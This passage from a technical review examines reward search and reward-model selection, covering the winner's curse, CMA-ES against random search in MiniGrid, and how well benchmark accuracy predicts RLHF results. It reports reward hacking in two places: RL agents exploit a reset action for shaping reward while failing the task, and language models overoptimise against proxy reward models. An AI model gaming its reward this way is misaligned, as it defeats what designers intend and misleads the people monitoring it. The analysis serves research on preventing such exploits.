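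Ong and Akimoto, who both also worked on GERS, propose a way to choose the length of the inner searches in *Accelerating Black-Box Bilevel Optimization with Rank-Based Upper-Level Value Function Approximation* (2026). Since CMA-ES needs only a ranking of the candidates, their method runs the inner searches in rounds and stops when the ranking hardly changes from one round to the next. It compares successive rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that keep their order minus the share that swap. The threshold is 0.7, so without ties the searches stop once fewer than 15% of pairs swap. Each inner search starts from whichever of several stored solutions works best for its candidate.

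On 19 test problems with 20 parameters at each level, the method solved 16 in at least half of its runs, compared with 10 and 11 for two earlier methods. Stopping early saved many evaluations on most problems. But on one problem, the ranking appeared to settle before the inner search had run long enough, and the method converged only when Ong and Akimoto turned early stopping off. The same could happen with rewards A and B, because A may still be ahead after another 81,920 steps. The tests used formulas rather than trained agents, so they don't show how well the rule works when training results vary by chance.

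Another approach keeps every agent and chooses which to train further. *ORSO* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) starts with a fixed set of reward functions written by a language model and gives each its own agent. The method repeatedly picks one agent, trains it for at most a hundredth of a normal run, and measures its task return. It gives agents with promising reward functions more training but still trains the others from time to time, so an agent that improves slowly at first has some chance to catch up.

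With a budget of 15 normal training runs, ORSO achieved a 56% higher task return than training an agent on each reward for the same fixed time. The rule ORSO uses to pick agents matters when there are many rewards. In a test with 48 and 96 rewards for Ant, rules that quickly favoured the early leaders did not beat the human-designed reward on average. The more balanced rule that Zhang and colleagues recommend consistently found a good reward. Their improved theoretical guarantee for this rule assumes that the best reward's total return is never behind the others', which excludes a case like B. GERS would also need considerable changes to use this approach, because it draws new weights in every generation and discards all agents but one.

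### Shared seeds and inherited policies

GERS partly protects against luck in validation, but not in training. It uses common random numbers, which means that all candidates in a generation are validated on the same 100 random seeds. These seeds set the robot's starting positions, and they change with each generation so that the search can't keep adapting to one set of positions. The 25 physical settings stay the same throughout.

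Candidates need only short training because they inherit a policy and don't have to learn to walk from the beginning. GERS also passes on PPO's second network, which predicts future rewards. The next generation starts from the best policy of the current one, even if an earlier policy scored higher. Usaratniwart and colleagues chose this rule so that a policy with one lucky score would not stay in place indefinitely, the way a lucky vertex does in Nelder–Mead.

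Inheritance also makes each reward's result depend on the policy it was tested on. The last set of weights did well when used for the final 81,920 steps of training an agent that had already trained on 99 other rewards. The reported returns belong to that final policy, so they don't show whether the same weights would train a new agent well.

### Better rewards or luckier policies

Each generation trains 60 copies of the policy that had the best validation score in the previous generation. This would tend to improve the policy even if all 60 rewards were identical, because PPO's randomness makes some copies better than others. Repeated selection can therefore explain rising scores without any progress in the reward weights, and it would also fit with a distribution that fails to narrow. Alternatively, many different weights may work about equally well, so CMA-ES may have found a good region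 without narrowing its distribution.

The shrinkage formula for the winner's curse gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. Let training luck change the policies' true validation returns with a standard deviation of s, and let the validation noise be equally large. The best of 60 normal draws is on average 2.32 standard deviations above the mean, so the selected policy is truly better than the average copy by

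2.32 × s² / √(s² + s²) = 1.64s

On Hopper, GERS gained 1,052 points over plain PPO, or about 10.5 per generation. Selection alone would produce this gain if s were 6.4, about 1% of plain PPO's return. This calculation assumes that the average copy is as good as its parent and that every gain lasts. But further training in the default environment may make the average copy worse, and the gains probably shrink as the policy improves. Even so, a small amount of training luck could explain much of the result.

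A developer who only wants a good policy may not mind if it is better because of luck in training. But it would then make sense to drop the reward search and select among PPO runs. Usaratniwart and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't separated the effect of the reward from luck in training, and they propose a test with a fixed reward.

That test would repeat the whole procedure with ν set to zero. It would start from the same pretrained policies, train 60 copies per generation for 81,920 steps with different training seeds, and use the same validation and selection. Its gain over plain PPO would measure the effect of selection, and any further gain from GERS would come from changing the rewards.

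Different rewards also make the 60 policies more varied, which gives selection a wider range to choose from even if CMA-ES learns nothing. A version that draws random weights from the initial distribution in every generation would measure this effect. New agents could also train on the weights found by the search, with no selection between them, to show whether the reward is useful on its own.

### Gradient-based alternatives

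Because the outer search learns only one score from each training run, a gradient with respect to the reward weights would be valuable. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes work from 2020 by Hu and colleagues, who derived such gradients for the weights of a shaping reward. For GERS, the chain rule gives

gradient of the outer score = (dθ*/dν)ᵀ ∇J_val

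where ∇J_val is the gradient of the validation return with respect to the policy's parameters. The factor dθ*/dν describes how the best policy changes with the reward. The standard formula for it requires solving equations with the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J_train. Hopper's policy network has about 17,600 parameters, so its Hessian has about 310 million entries.

Saxena, Gaur and Aggarwal (2026), in *Hypergradient-based Bilevel Reinforcement Learning with Improved Sample Complexity*, avoid the Hessian by adding a bonus for random behaviour, with strength τ, to the inner reward. If the network can represent it, the best policy then has the form

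π(a | s) = exp((Q(s, a) − V(s)) / τ)

Q(s, a) is the expected future reward, including later bonuses, after action a in state s, and V(s) is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. When a reward weight changes, the log-probability of an action changes by (∇Q − ∇V)/τ. For a linear reward like GERS's, ∇Q is the expected discounted sum of the features φ from that action onwards, which the developer can estimate from recorded episodes. According to the paper's analysis, reducing the error tenfold takes roughly a hundred times as many samples, compared with a thousand times for the best earlier method.

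*Sample-Efficient Hypergradient Estimation for Decentralized Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning* (Kudo, Tanabe, Akimoto and colleagues, 2026) uses the same form of policy. Its method estimates how much each action helps the outer objective compared with the agent's average action in that state, then changes the outer parameters to make helpful actions more attractive to the agent. In one test, the designer of a small grid world placed penalties to steer an agent past a target cell. The method did better than the earlier methods tested, some of which got stuck at placing no penalties. It also did best at choosing eight insulation and airflow settings for a simulated building.

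In both tests, a separate algorithm calculated the agent's best policy for each setting, so unfinished training was not a problem. The gradient formula assumes the agent follows its best policy, so it would be only approximate for agents trained as briefly as those in GERS. The PPO agents in GERS also had no bonus for random behaviour.

Zeng, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *A Hessian-Free Actor-Critic Algorithm for Bi-Level Reinforcement Learning*, address unfinished training more directly. Their algorithm updates the policy and the outer parameters in a single loop, without solving the inner problem exactly each time, and gradually reduces the bonus for random behaviour. They prove that it converges to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero, if the inner problem meets a certain condition. They tested it on a grid world and on a language model trained to write happy tweets.

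All these methods need records of the agent's behaviour, so they can't replace CMA-ES in GERS. If developers could record the validation episodes, they could also train the agent there directly, as domain randomisation does.

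## Grid worlds: a pre-registered search over twelve reward parameters

GERS kept improving one agent throughout its search, so nobody knows whether its final reward weights would help a new agent. In a single-author preprint, Metoyer trained every agent from scratch and then tested the chosen rewards on 20 new agents per task. Metoyer also pre-registered the study, publishing the code, the search settings and the planned statistical tests before the first search run, so the results couldn't influence the choice of tests.

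The tasks come from MiniGrid, a collection of small grid worlds in which the agent has seven actions and sees a 7 × 7 patch of squares. In DoorKey, the agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. In UnlockPickup, it must fetch a key, unlock a door and pick up a box in the next room. The task reward comes only at the end of a successful episode, and agents trained on it alone rarely succeed. In the final runs, 8 of 20 such agents learned DoorKey and none learned UnlockPickup.

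### Four needs with three numbers each

Metoyer adds a second reward that treats the agent as having four needs. Four kinds of event relieve them: seeing a new view, picking up an object, dropping one, and changing the state of a door or box (a toggle). Each need h starts an episode at 0.5 and then changes at every step:

h_new = h + g − s·e, kept between 0 and 1

Here g is the refill rate, s is the relief, and e is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise. The agent's total drive is a weighted sum of the squared needs, and the extra reward for a step is the amount by which the drive falls:

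V = Σ wₖhₖ², reward = V(before) − V(after)

The twelve parameters are a weight, a relief and a refill rate for each of the four needs. A weight can be negative, in which case the event reduces the agent's reward.

The reward that Metoyer eventually chose from the CMA-ES search gives pickups a weight of 0.632 and a relief of 0.633. The first pickup reduces the need to zero and yields a reward of 0.632 × 0.5², or 0.158. The refill rate for pickups is zero, so later ones in the same episode yield no reward.

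A need that refills can reward pointless repetition. *Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) had earlier tested a hand-designed reward of the same form, but with needs that did refill. When the needs refilled fully in 30 steps, 18 of 20 DoorKey agents kept picking up objects or moving the door instead of solving the task.

### 240 candidates with six training runs each

To score a candidate, Metoyer trained six agents on it with PPO, three on each task, for about two million steps each. The score is the success rate averaged over all of training, so a candidate scores higher if agents learn sooner. The extra reward doesn't count towards the score, so a candidate can't do well just by giving agents more reward.

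CMA-ES proposed 120 candidates in twelve generations of ten. Random search drew another 120 uniformly from the same space, and Metoyer published that list in advance too. Metoyer then re-evaluated the three best candidates from each method with ten new seeds per task and chose the best of each three as that method's reward. The search and re-evaluation took 1,560 training runs and cost about $22 in cloud computing.

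| Method | Candidate | Search score | Re-evaluated score | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
| CMA-ES | 113 (chosen) | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random search | 57 (chosen) | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random search | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random search | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

During the search, every CMA-ES finalist had scored higher than every random-search finalist. On the new seeds the order was completely reversed.

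The scores fell about as much as the winner's curse would predict. In later runs with the chosen CMA-ES reward, the scores of single agents had a standard deviation of 0.058 on DoorKey and 0.187 on UnlockPickup. A combined score from three seeds per task then has a standard deviation of about 0.057, nearly all of it from UnlockPickup. If the last 40 CMA-ES candidates were equally good and their noise was independent, their three highest scores would be too high by about 0.10 on average. The actual average fall was 0.13.

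The winner's curse should affect random search less, because its candidates were scattered over the whole space and differed more in real quality than the later CMA-ES candidates. Most of the random-search candidates were poor, with an average score of about 0.14. But even a weaker winner's curse would lower the random-search finalists' scores slightly, and the scores of all three rose.

### A third measurement

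Metoyer offers the competing explanation that the two methods used different seeds for re-evaluation. If the ten seeds for random search happened to suit most rewards, all three of its finalists would have risen together. If the ten for CMA-ES were unfavorable, they would have exaggerated its falls. The type of processor also added some noise, because the same seed gave slightly different results on different machines. Metoyer tested neither explanation.

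The final evaluation helps to separate them because it trained 20 new agents per task on each chosen reward, using the same seeds for both rewards. Averaging the results from its two training tasks gives a third score for each reward.

| Chosen reward | Search, 3 seeds per task | Re-evaluation, 10 seeds | Final runs, 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.692 | 0.596 | 0.593 |
| Random search | 0.610 | 0.632 | 0.581 |

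The CMA-ES reward's score stayed close to its re-evaluation score, so its re-evaluation seeds were probably not unlucky, and most of its initial lead was luck. The random-search reward lost slightly more than it had gained on re-evaluation. This is consistent with favourable re-evaluation seeds, though some of the loss may come from a second, smaller winner's curse, because Metoyer chose that reward as the best of three re-evaluated ones. The remaining difference of about 0.012 is less than half its standard error.

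Giving all six finalists the same re-evaluation seeds would have made the comparison cleaner without extra computation. The search already shared seeds within each generation and changed them for the next, as GERS did in validation. *Pitfalls and Best Practices in Algorithm Configuration* (2017) shows why changing seeds matters. An optimiser tuning a program for solving logic problems always used one seed and quickly found settings that did very well on it, but the gain didn't carry over to other seeds.

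However, changing seeds means that a generation with easy seeds will have ten inflated scores. Two of the three CMA-ES finalists, 92 and 94, came from the same generation.

Schneider, Bischl and Feurer (2025), in *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization*, found a similar trade-off when tuning classifiers on small datasets. When they scored each candidate on a single split into training and validation data, using one common accuracy measure, drawing a new split for every candidate made the winner's score more misleading but led to better choices.

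An inflated score and a bad choice are therefore separate problems. Schneider and colleagues call the second problem overtuning, meaning that the search abandons a truly better setting for one that only looks better. They reanalysed a large collection of tuning runs and found no overtuning in about 60% of them. In about 10%, the final setting was worse than the one the search had started with. These figures exclude runs in which tuning hardly improved anything. In Metoyer's data, the CMA-ES score was clearly inflated, but the reward CMA-ES found was about as good as its rival on the training tasks.

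### Random search as a baseline

One run of each method is too few to conclude that CMA-ES was no better than random search. Each run produced one chosen reward, and a different seed for CMA-ES or a different list of random candidates would have produced another. The 20 agents per task give a fairly precise value for each of the two rewards, but they don't measure how much the result of a search varies from one run to the next. Metoyer makes this point too. Repeating both searches ten times would have cost roughly $220 at the same prices.

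Random search has done well elsewhere when measurements are few. In *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023) compared three methods for tuning the settings of reinforcement-learning algorithms with a budget of ten full training runs. Random search came second overall, although on one task it sometimes failed to find a good setting.

Metoyer suggests why random search was enough here. High-scoring candidates tended to have a positive weight on pickups, a positive weight on toggles, and no refilling of either of the two needs. A random draw has each of these four properties half the time, so about one draw in sixteen has all four, which is seven or eight of the 120 candidates. Both chosen rewards have all four properties.

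This account is a rough guess made after the fact, but it shows when random search would stop being enough. If eight such choices mattered, one draw in 256 would have them all right, and 120 draws would include one only about 37% of the time. CMA-ES could then have an advantage, provided that six training runs per candidate were enough to rank the candidates usefully.

### A task the search never used

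Metoyer chose KeyCorridorS3R2 as the held-out task. The agent has to find a key in a side room, unlock a different door and pick up the ball behind it. There are also several other closed doors. The table gives the average score for each reward and, in brackets, how many of 20 agents learned the task. Episodic novelty is a standard bonus for views that the agent has rarely seen in the current episode.

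| Reward | DoorKey | UnlockPickup | KeyCorridorS3R2 (held out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 0.837 (20) | 0.349 (8) | 0.457 (4) |
| Random search | 0.867 (20) | 0.294 (3) | 0.298 (0) |
| Task reward only | 0.286 (8) | 0.003 (0) | 0.004 (0) |
| Episodic novelty | 0.603 (17) | 0.006 (0) | 0.064 (0) |
| Hand-wired | 0.903 (20) | 0.073 (1) | 0.768 (20) |

The pre-registered prediction was that the CMA-ES reward would beat the first three alternatives on every task. It did so in seven of nine tests, including all three on the held-out task. Both failures were against the random-search reward on the training tasks. On UnlockPickup the CMA-ES reward was ahead by 0.055, but this could easily be chance (p = 0.19). On DoorKey it was behind. The tests were one-sided, so the p-value of 0.981 on DoorKey implies about 0.02 for a test of whether the CMA-ES reward was worse, before any correction for multiple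 tests.

On the held-out task, the CMA-ES reward led by 0.159 (p = 0.00015). Nothing in the training scores suggested such a difference. Both rewards give about 0.10 for the first toggle. The difference may be because the CMA-ES reward also gives 0.158 for the first pickup and 0.24 for the first drop, while the random-search reward gives about 0.01 for the pickup and slightly penalises drops.

MiniGrid agents can carry only one object, so in UnlockPickup and KeyCorridor they have to put the key down before they can pick up the target. They don't have to do this in DoorKey, which may explain why it is the only task where the random-search reward did better. The explanation is uncertain, though, because among the 120 random candidates, those with a positive weight on drops scored lower on average than those with a negative one (0.105 against 0.171).

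The hand-wired reward comes from Metoyer's earlier paper. On KeyCorridor, it counts only key pickups and the opening of the initially locked door, so it encodes the designer's knowledge of which events matter. All 20 agents learned the task with it, compared with 4 for the CMA-ES reward. On UnlockPickup, it counts any pickup and any toggle, and it did much worse than the searched rewards.

Metoyer suspects that the CMA-ES reward loses its influence too early on KeyCorridor. The agent receives it for the first door it opens, which may be one on the way to the key, and then receives nothing for opening the locked one. The hand-wired reward for opening the locked door grows as the need refills. The saved records don't include door openings, so nobody can check this explanation. The two rewards also differ both in which events count and in whether the needs refill. Training agents on the CMA-ES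 reward with the hand-wired events would show how much of the difference comes from the events alone.

### A free reset

Metoyer then trained new DoorKey agents on the CMA-ES reward and gave them a way to cheat. MiniGrid's "done" action, which normally does nothing in these tasks, now set all four needs to zero. The average score fell from 0.829 to 0.136, and the number of agents that learned the task fell from 20 of 20 to 4 of 20.

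The reward formula pays for a reset because it pays for any fall in the drive, whatever the cause. A reset brings V to zero, so the agent receives the whole current drive at once. At the first step every need is 0.5, which makes this payment

V(start) = 0.25 × (0.554 + 0.632 + 0.966 + 0.406) = 0.64

The four numbers are the weights for views, pickups, drops and toggles. Metoyer calculated this sum before running the test and, because it was positive, registered the prediction that learning would collapse.

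Pressing the button repeatedly doesn't get an agent much more reward. Without discounting, the extra rewards in an episode add up to V(start) − V(end), because the drive values in between cancel. With positive weights V can't be negative, so no agent can get more than 0.64 in extra reward per episode, with or without the button. Solving DoorKey gives up to about 0.98 more. An agent that pressed the button once and then solved the task would get about 1.6, so the best policy still solves the task.

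The agents still failed, as the earlier paper had found with the hand-designed reward. In DoorKey, 2 of 80 agents learned the task with a reset action, compared with 71 of 80 without one. Metoyer calculated that the best solution on each of 200 layouts would earn at least 1.46 in discounted reward at the refill rates tested, but the trained agents earned about 0.7.

Part of the reason may be that a reset uses up the guidance the reward was meant to give. In the CMA-ES reward, the needs for pickups, drops and toggles never refill, so after one press these events earn no reward for the rest of the episode. An untrained agent choosing randomly among seven actions presses the button within 20 steps about 95% of the time, usually before it has done anything useful with the key. After that, it has little to learn from except the rare task reward.

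That would make the agents about as bad as those trained on the task reward alone, but they seem to have been worse (0.136 against 0.286). The two groups used different seeds, and no registered test compared them. The earlier paper has better evidence because it used the same seeds for both groups. With one standard PPO setting, 11 of 20 agents learned DoorKey from the task reward alone, and 1 of 20 learned it with the resettable reward. Metoyer's untested explanation is that PPO rescales its learning signal within each batch of data, and that the frequent small rewards for resets then outweigh the rare successes.

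Late in training, the agents pressed the button on 7.9% of steps, less than the 14.3% expected from random choice. Their behaviour stayed close to random, yet they collected 0.637 of the possible 0.64 in extra reward per episode. Agents without the button collected 0.592, so a designer who monitored only the extra reward would have thought the failing agents were slightly better.

Re-evaluation couldn't have revealed any of this because "done" did nothing during the search, so two candidates could reward a reset very differently and still get exactly the same score. The difference between 0.829 and 0.136 is a proxy gap, and finding it required testing in a different environment or reading the formula.

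By the same formula, the random-search reward would give only 0.175 for a reset at the first step. Metoyer didn't train agents on that reward with the button, so it isn't known whether a smaller amount does less damage.

### Adding exploits and tasks to the search

Metoyer recommends including foreseeable exploits in the search environment and searching over tasks that differ more in structure. Scoring each candidate with and without the button would double the number of training runs, which is feasible here. The scores would then steer CMA-ES away from rewards that break when agents can reset them.

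But the twelve-number form may not include any reward that passes the test. A reset at the first step gives no positive reward only if the four weights add up to zero or less, so the function would have to penalize some events in order to reward others. Even then, a reset would empty the needs and remove the later bonuses. Needs that refill would bring the bonuses back, but the hand-designed reward had such needs and still failed at both refill rates Metoyer tried with the button.

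Adding a thirteenth parameter, a penalty for each press, might work better. In the earlier paper, all 20 agents learned DoorKey again with a penalty of 0.1 per press, but only 3 of 20 did with a penalty of 0.01. Metoyer had predicted that even 0.1 would be too small. A search could tune such a penalty, but only for an action the designer already knows is a problem.

Many exploits come as a surprise. *Minding Motivation* (2025) describes game-playing agents with a novelty bonus that stood next to hazards because being there was rare and so earned the bonus. It suggests keeping the benefits of such bonuses with less of the harm by using policy-invariant methods, in which the extra reward can't change which policy is best.

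Metoyer's reward is already close to this form. If each step gave an extra reward of V(before) − γV(after), where γ is the discount factor, and the drive counted as zero at the end of an episode, every policy would receive exactly V(start) in discounted extra reward. A reset could then not increase the total. The extra reward would not change which policy is best, but in Metoyer's experiments the best policy was already to solve the task, and PPO failed to find it. A reset would also still give the whole drive as reward at once and leave none for the key and the door.

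*BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2025) presents a more general theory for predicting exploits of added rewards and gives broad conditions under which the harm from those exploits is bounded. Designers could use such conditions to rule out some bad rewards without a list of known exploits. They would still have to train agents to find out whether a particular learning algorithm works well with a given reward.

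The case for more varied tasks is stronger. Metoyer's search used two tasks and three seeds. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments that chose an algorithm's settings on two of six environments and judged them on all six. The conclusions varied a lot between experiments, and even more when the choice relied on three seeds instead of 100. The variation was notably smaller when the settings were chosen on three environments.

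DoorKey and UnlockPickup are also similar because each has one key and one door. A search that included a task with several doors could have favoured rewards that continue until the right door opens. Metoyer could not then use that task as the held-out test and would need a new one. Finding one isn't trivial, because three of the four held-out candidates failed the selection rule for being too easy or too hard, and KeyCorridorS3R2 only just passed.

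## Reward models and AI judges chosen by agreement with human labels

Metoyer needed six training runs to score one candidate reward. Developers of language models usually compare reward models without training runs. They collect pairs of answers to the same prompt, have people label the better answer in each pair, and count how often the reward model gives that answer the higher reward. They choose AI judges, which are language models that grade answers by written instructions, in much the same way. The share of pairs ranked correctly, called accuracy, is a proxy for what developers want from a reward model, which is to improve another language model trained on its rewards. The most accurate reward model isn't always the best at this.

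### Fitting by gradient, choosing by search

A language-model reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, describe the standard way to fit it. The Bradley–Terry model converts the rewards of two answers into the probability that people prefer the first:

P(first preferred) = exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂))

Only the difference between the rewards matters. A lead of 1 gives a probability of 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%. Training minimises the average over all labelled pairs of

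loss = log(1 + exp(r_rejected − r_chosen))

If the chosen answer leads by 1, the loss is 0.31, and each small increase in the lead reduces it by 0.27 times that increase. If the chosen answer is behind by 1, the loss is 1.31 and the multiplier is 0.73, so wrongly ranked pairs have the most influence on the weights. The loss is smooth, like the one Hopkins and May used for translation, and developers can fit billions of weights by following its gradient.

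Developers can't use the training gradient to choose the pretrained model, the labelled data, the learning rate or when to stop training. They therefore train several versions and keep the most accurate one. For an AI judge, they may try different prompts instead. This is a derivative-free search over a nonsmooth objective, because accuracy on 3,000 pairs changes in steps of 0.033 percentage points.

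### How much of a lead in accuracy is luck

If a reward model ranks 90% of all such pairs correctly, its accuracy on a random sample of 3,000 has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 3,000), or about 0.55 percentage points. The highest of 50 independent normal draws is on average 2.25 standard deviations above the mean. The highest-scoring of 50 equally accurate models would therefore appear about 1.2 points more accurate than it is.

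Developers normally test all candidates on the same pairs. This makes comparisons less noisy, as common random numbers do in simulations, because only pairs on which two models disagree affect the difference between their scores. Two models that are each right on 90% of pairs, with independent errors, would disagree on 18% of them. If similar models disagree on only 6%, the variance of the difference is a third as large, and the winner's score overstates its accuracy by about 0.7 points instead of 1.2.

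Testing models on the same pairs does not correct wrong labels. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) say that human annotators typically agree 60% to 75% of the time, and they mislabel a quarter of their training pairs to simulate this. If a quarter of test labels were wrong at random, a model that ranks 90% of pairs correctly would score only 70%, and a true lead of 2 points would shrink to 1, though the order of the models would stay the same on average.

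Systematic errors in human labels can change which reward model ranks higher. Suppose annotators wrongly prefer the longer answer in 3% of pairs. A reward model that has learned the same bias can agree with the labels up to 3 percentage points more often than one that judges those pairs correctly.

### Equal accuracy, different overoptimisation

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested how well accuracy predicts the result of optimisation. They trained ten reward models from the same eight-billion-parameter language model, flipping a different share of the training labels for each. Each reward model in turn played the part of the true objective while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each one, they measured

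share of possible gain = gain from optimising the proxy / gain from optimising the true reward

with both gains measured in true reward. The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO. The 90 combinations reuse ten models, so they carry less information than 90 separate experiments would. Even so, proxies with similar accuracy often led to quite different results.

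A simple model explains why this was surprising. Let the proxy reward be the true reward plus an independent error, both normal, with standard deviations s and e. The expected share of a lead in proxy reward that is real, d, is then the shrinkage factor from the winner's curse, s² / (s² + e²), except that the error is now permanent. Wen and colleagues use d to describe the degree of overoptimisation. They calculate its relation to accuracy numerically, but the integral also has a short solution:

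accuracy = ½ + arcsin(√d) / π

Under these assumptions, about 21% of any proxy gain is real when accuracy is 65%, 50% when it is 75%, and 90% when it is 90%. A developer could then predict how the proxy behaves under optimisation from its accuracy alone.

The best-of-n experiments did not fit this curve well. With one reward model as the true objective, the true reward hardly fell as selection became stronger. With another, it fell noticeably for nearly all proxies, including some of similar accuracy. Independent, normally distributed errors can't produce such a fall, so in some combinations the errors must have been concentrated among the highest-scoring answers, which average accuracy doesn't measure.

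Wen and colleagues also looked for more informative test data. Ranking five answers per prompt instead of two raised the correlation with PPO results only from 0.64 to 0.67. The most informative pairs for best-of-n contained a middling answer and a poor one, while those for PPO, which moves the model further, contained a very good answer and a middling one.

### An accurate reward model can teach slowly

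Accuracy also leaves out how far apart the rewards are. Suppose a language model gives two answers with equal probability. One reward model scores them 0.51 and 0.49, and another scores them 0.9 and 0.1. Both rank the pair correctly. If p is the probability of the better answer and its log-odds are the only parameter, the slope of the average reward is

p(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

The slope is 0.005 with the first reward model and 0.2 with the second, so at the same learning rate the second one initially trains the language model 40 times as fast.

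Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) generalize this in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* They define reward variance as the variance of the rewards across the language model's current answers to a prompt. In the example, it is 0.0001 for the first reward model and 0.16 for the second. They prove that the training time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3. If that average is a thousand times smaller, the lower limit on training time is ten times higher.

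This holds however accurate the reward model is. A reward model can rank every possible answer correctly and still give nearly the same reward to all the likely ones. Razin and colleagues prove, for a simplified language model with a separate parameter for every answer, that training with such a reward model can be arbitrarily slow. Training with an almost completely inaccurate reward model can be fast if it gives a high reward to one good answer that the language model already produces fairly often. Reward variance also depends on the language model, so the best reward model for one language model may be a poor choice for another.

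In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter language model and treated a large reward model, ArmoRM, as the true objective. After putting all rewards on the same scale, they compared five learned proxies with an artificial reward that kept ArmoRM's ranking but shrank the differences between its scores. The table shows three of the proxies. "Own answers" come from the language model before training, and "other answers" come from a standard dataset.

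| Reward used for training | Reward variance | Accuracy, own answers | Accuracy, other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained only on own answers | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained half on own answers | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| Proxy trained only on other answers | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Compressed true reward | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| True reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

Training on the compressed reward raised the true reward much more slowly than training on less accurate proxies did. For the first couple of passes through the training prompts, training on a proxy even raised the true reward more than training on the true reward did. With longer training on a proxy, however, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall as the language model exploited the proxy's errors. A developer might therefore prefer a different reward model for a short training run than for a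 long one.

After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.51 with accuracy on other answers, and 0.94 with an average of variance and accuracy. These correlations come from only six rewards, one of which the researchers built to be accurate and slow, so the negative correlation may not be typical. Variance alone doesn't reliably predict the gain in true reward either. In a second experiment with four public reward models, one had the highest variance for every language model and produced the largest gain in proxy reward, but it was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward.

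Multiplying all rewards by ten would raise their variance a hundredfold without adding information, and Razin and colleagues warn that this can cause problems. They leave open how best to train reward models with more useful variance.

Best-of-n selection depends only on the order of the rewards, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. This helps explain why accuracy predicted best-of-n results better than PPO results in Wen and colleagues' tests.

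### What benchmark scores predict

Malik and colleagues found an even larger difference between the two uses. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, has 1,865 prompts in six areas, including factual accuracy, mathematics and safety. In most areas the reward model must pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. About 70% of the prompts are real user questions that had not appeared in public datasets, which limits the chance that a reward model has trained on them.

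For best-of-n, they generated 16 answers per prompt on seven other tests and had each of 113 reward models choose from the same answers. The correlation between a model's benchmark score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. But the 113 models varied widely in quality, and a developer usually chooses among the good ones. If the relation is a straight line with equal scatter throughout, the correlation drops to about 0.51 among models whose scores are a third as spread out. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the top reward models of the time, scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with results after training.

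Small differences in score also mean little. The overall score weights each area equally, although one has 102 prompts and another 495, which gives a model with typical results a standard error of roughly 1.2 points. Eight of the leading models scored between 75.3 and 76.7. Some labels came from AI systems. For factual accuracy, Malik and colleagues accepted a label when two language models agreed on it, so a reward model that makes the same mistakes as those two would score higher.

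For PPO, Malik and colleagues trained the same eight-billion-parameter language model with 17 different reward models. Very low benchmark scores predicted poor results, but reward models that scored from 49.8 to 68.5 worked about equally well, provided they suited the language model. A reward model built from a different base model than the language model often produced no improvement, even with a top benchmark score. Training the reward model on different kinds of prompts from those used in PPO also hurt results. They advise developers to copy the recipe of a leading reward model and apply it to their own base model, instead of downloading the finished one.

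A benchmark closer to the intended use may predict downstream results better. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026), which tests whether reward models can follow individual users' preferences, reports that its scores correlate significantly more strongly with best-of-n and PPO results than those of other benchmarks.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, found that extra accuracy in a reward model can be harmful even when it belongs to the same family as the language model. They trained AI judges to compare short stories, then used the judges' verdicts to train story-writing models. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. A judge with 32 billion parameters, trained on Reddit votes, stood in for the true objective.

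The reasoning judges agreed with this reference judge more often than the verdict-only judges did at every size. But the verdict-only judges trained the better writer in seven of eight comparisons. At their best points, these writers led by 126 Elo on average, a win rate of about 67% on the usual scale. Stopping a judge's training earlier could also help. A reasoning judge saved after 250 training steps trained a better writer than the same judge after 300 steps, although its accuracy was lower (79.2% versus 82.3%).

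The reference judge was a verdict-only model from the same family, so it may have favoured writers trained by similar judges. When Raychev and colleagues had another language model compare outputs for 80 prompts, it chose the writers trained by verdict-only judges in only 42 cases. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so the experiment can't show whether the reasoning itself was the problem. The results are evidence that a more accurate judge can train worse writers, but weaker evidence that verdict-only judges are better in general.

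### Searching for a judge's prompt

When the candidate is a prompt, the optimiser needs a way to propose new text. *AutoRefine* (2026) uses a language model for this in a search for prompts that make an AI judge assess code changes correctly:

1. The judge assesses about 125 labelled code changes with the current prompt.
2. For each disagreement with a label, a second language model reads the judge's explanation and proposes edits to the prompt. Every new reason to reject a change needs a matching reason to accept one, so that the judge doesn't gradually come to reject everything.
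3. Another call applies the edits within a length limit.
4. After at most five rounds, a separate set of labelled changes decides which prompt to keep.

The score is Scott's π, which corrects agreement for chance:

π = (A − C) / (1 − C)

A is the observed agreement. C is the agreement expected by chance, calculated from each verdict's average share across the judge's answers and the labels. If 80% of the changes are acceptable and a useless judge accepts every change, the judge's plain accuracy, A, is 0.80. The average share of acceptances is 90%, so C is 0.9² + 0.1², or 0.82, and π is about −0.11.

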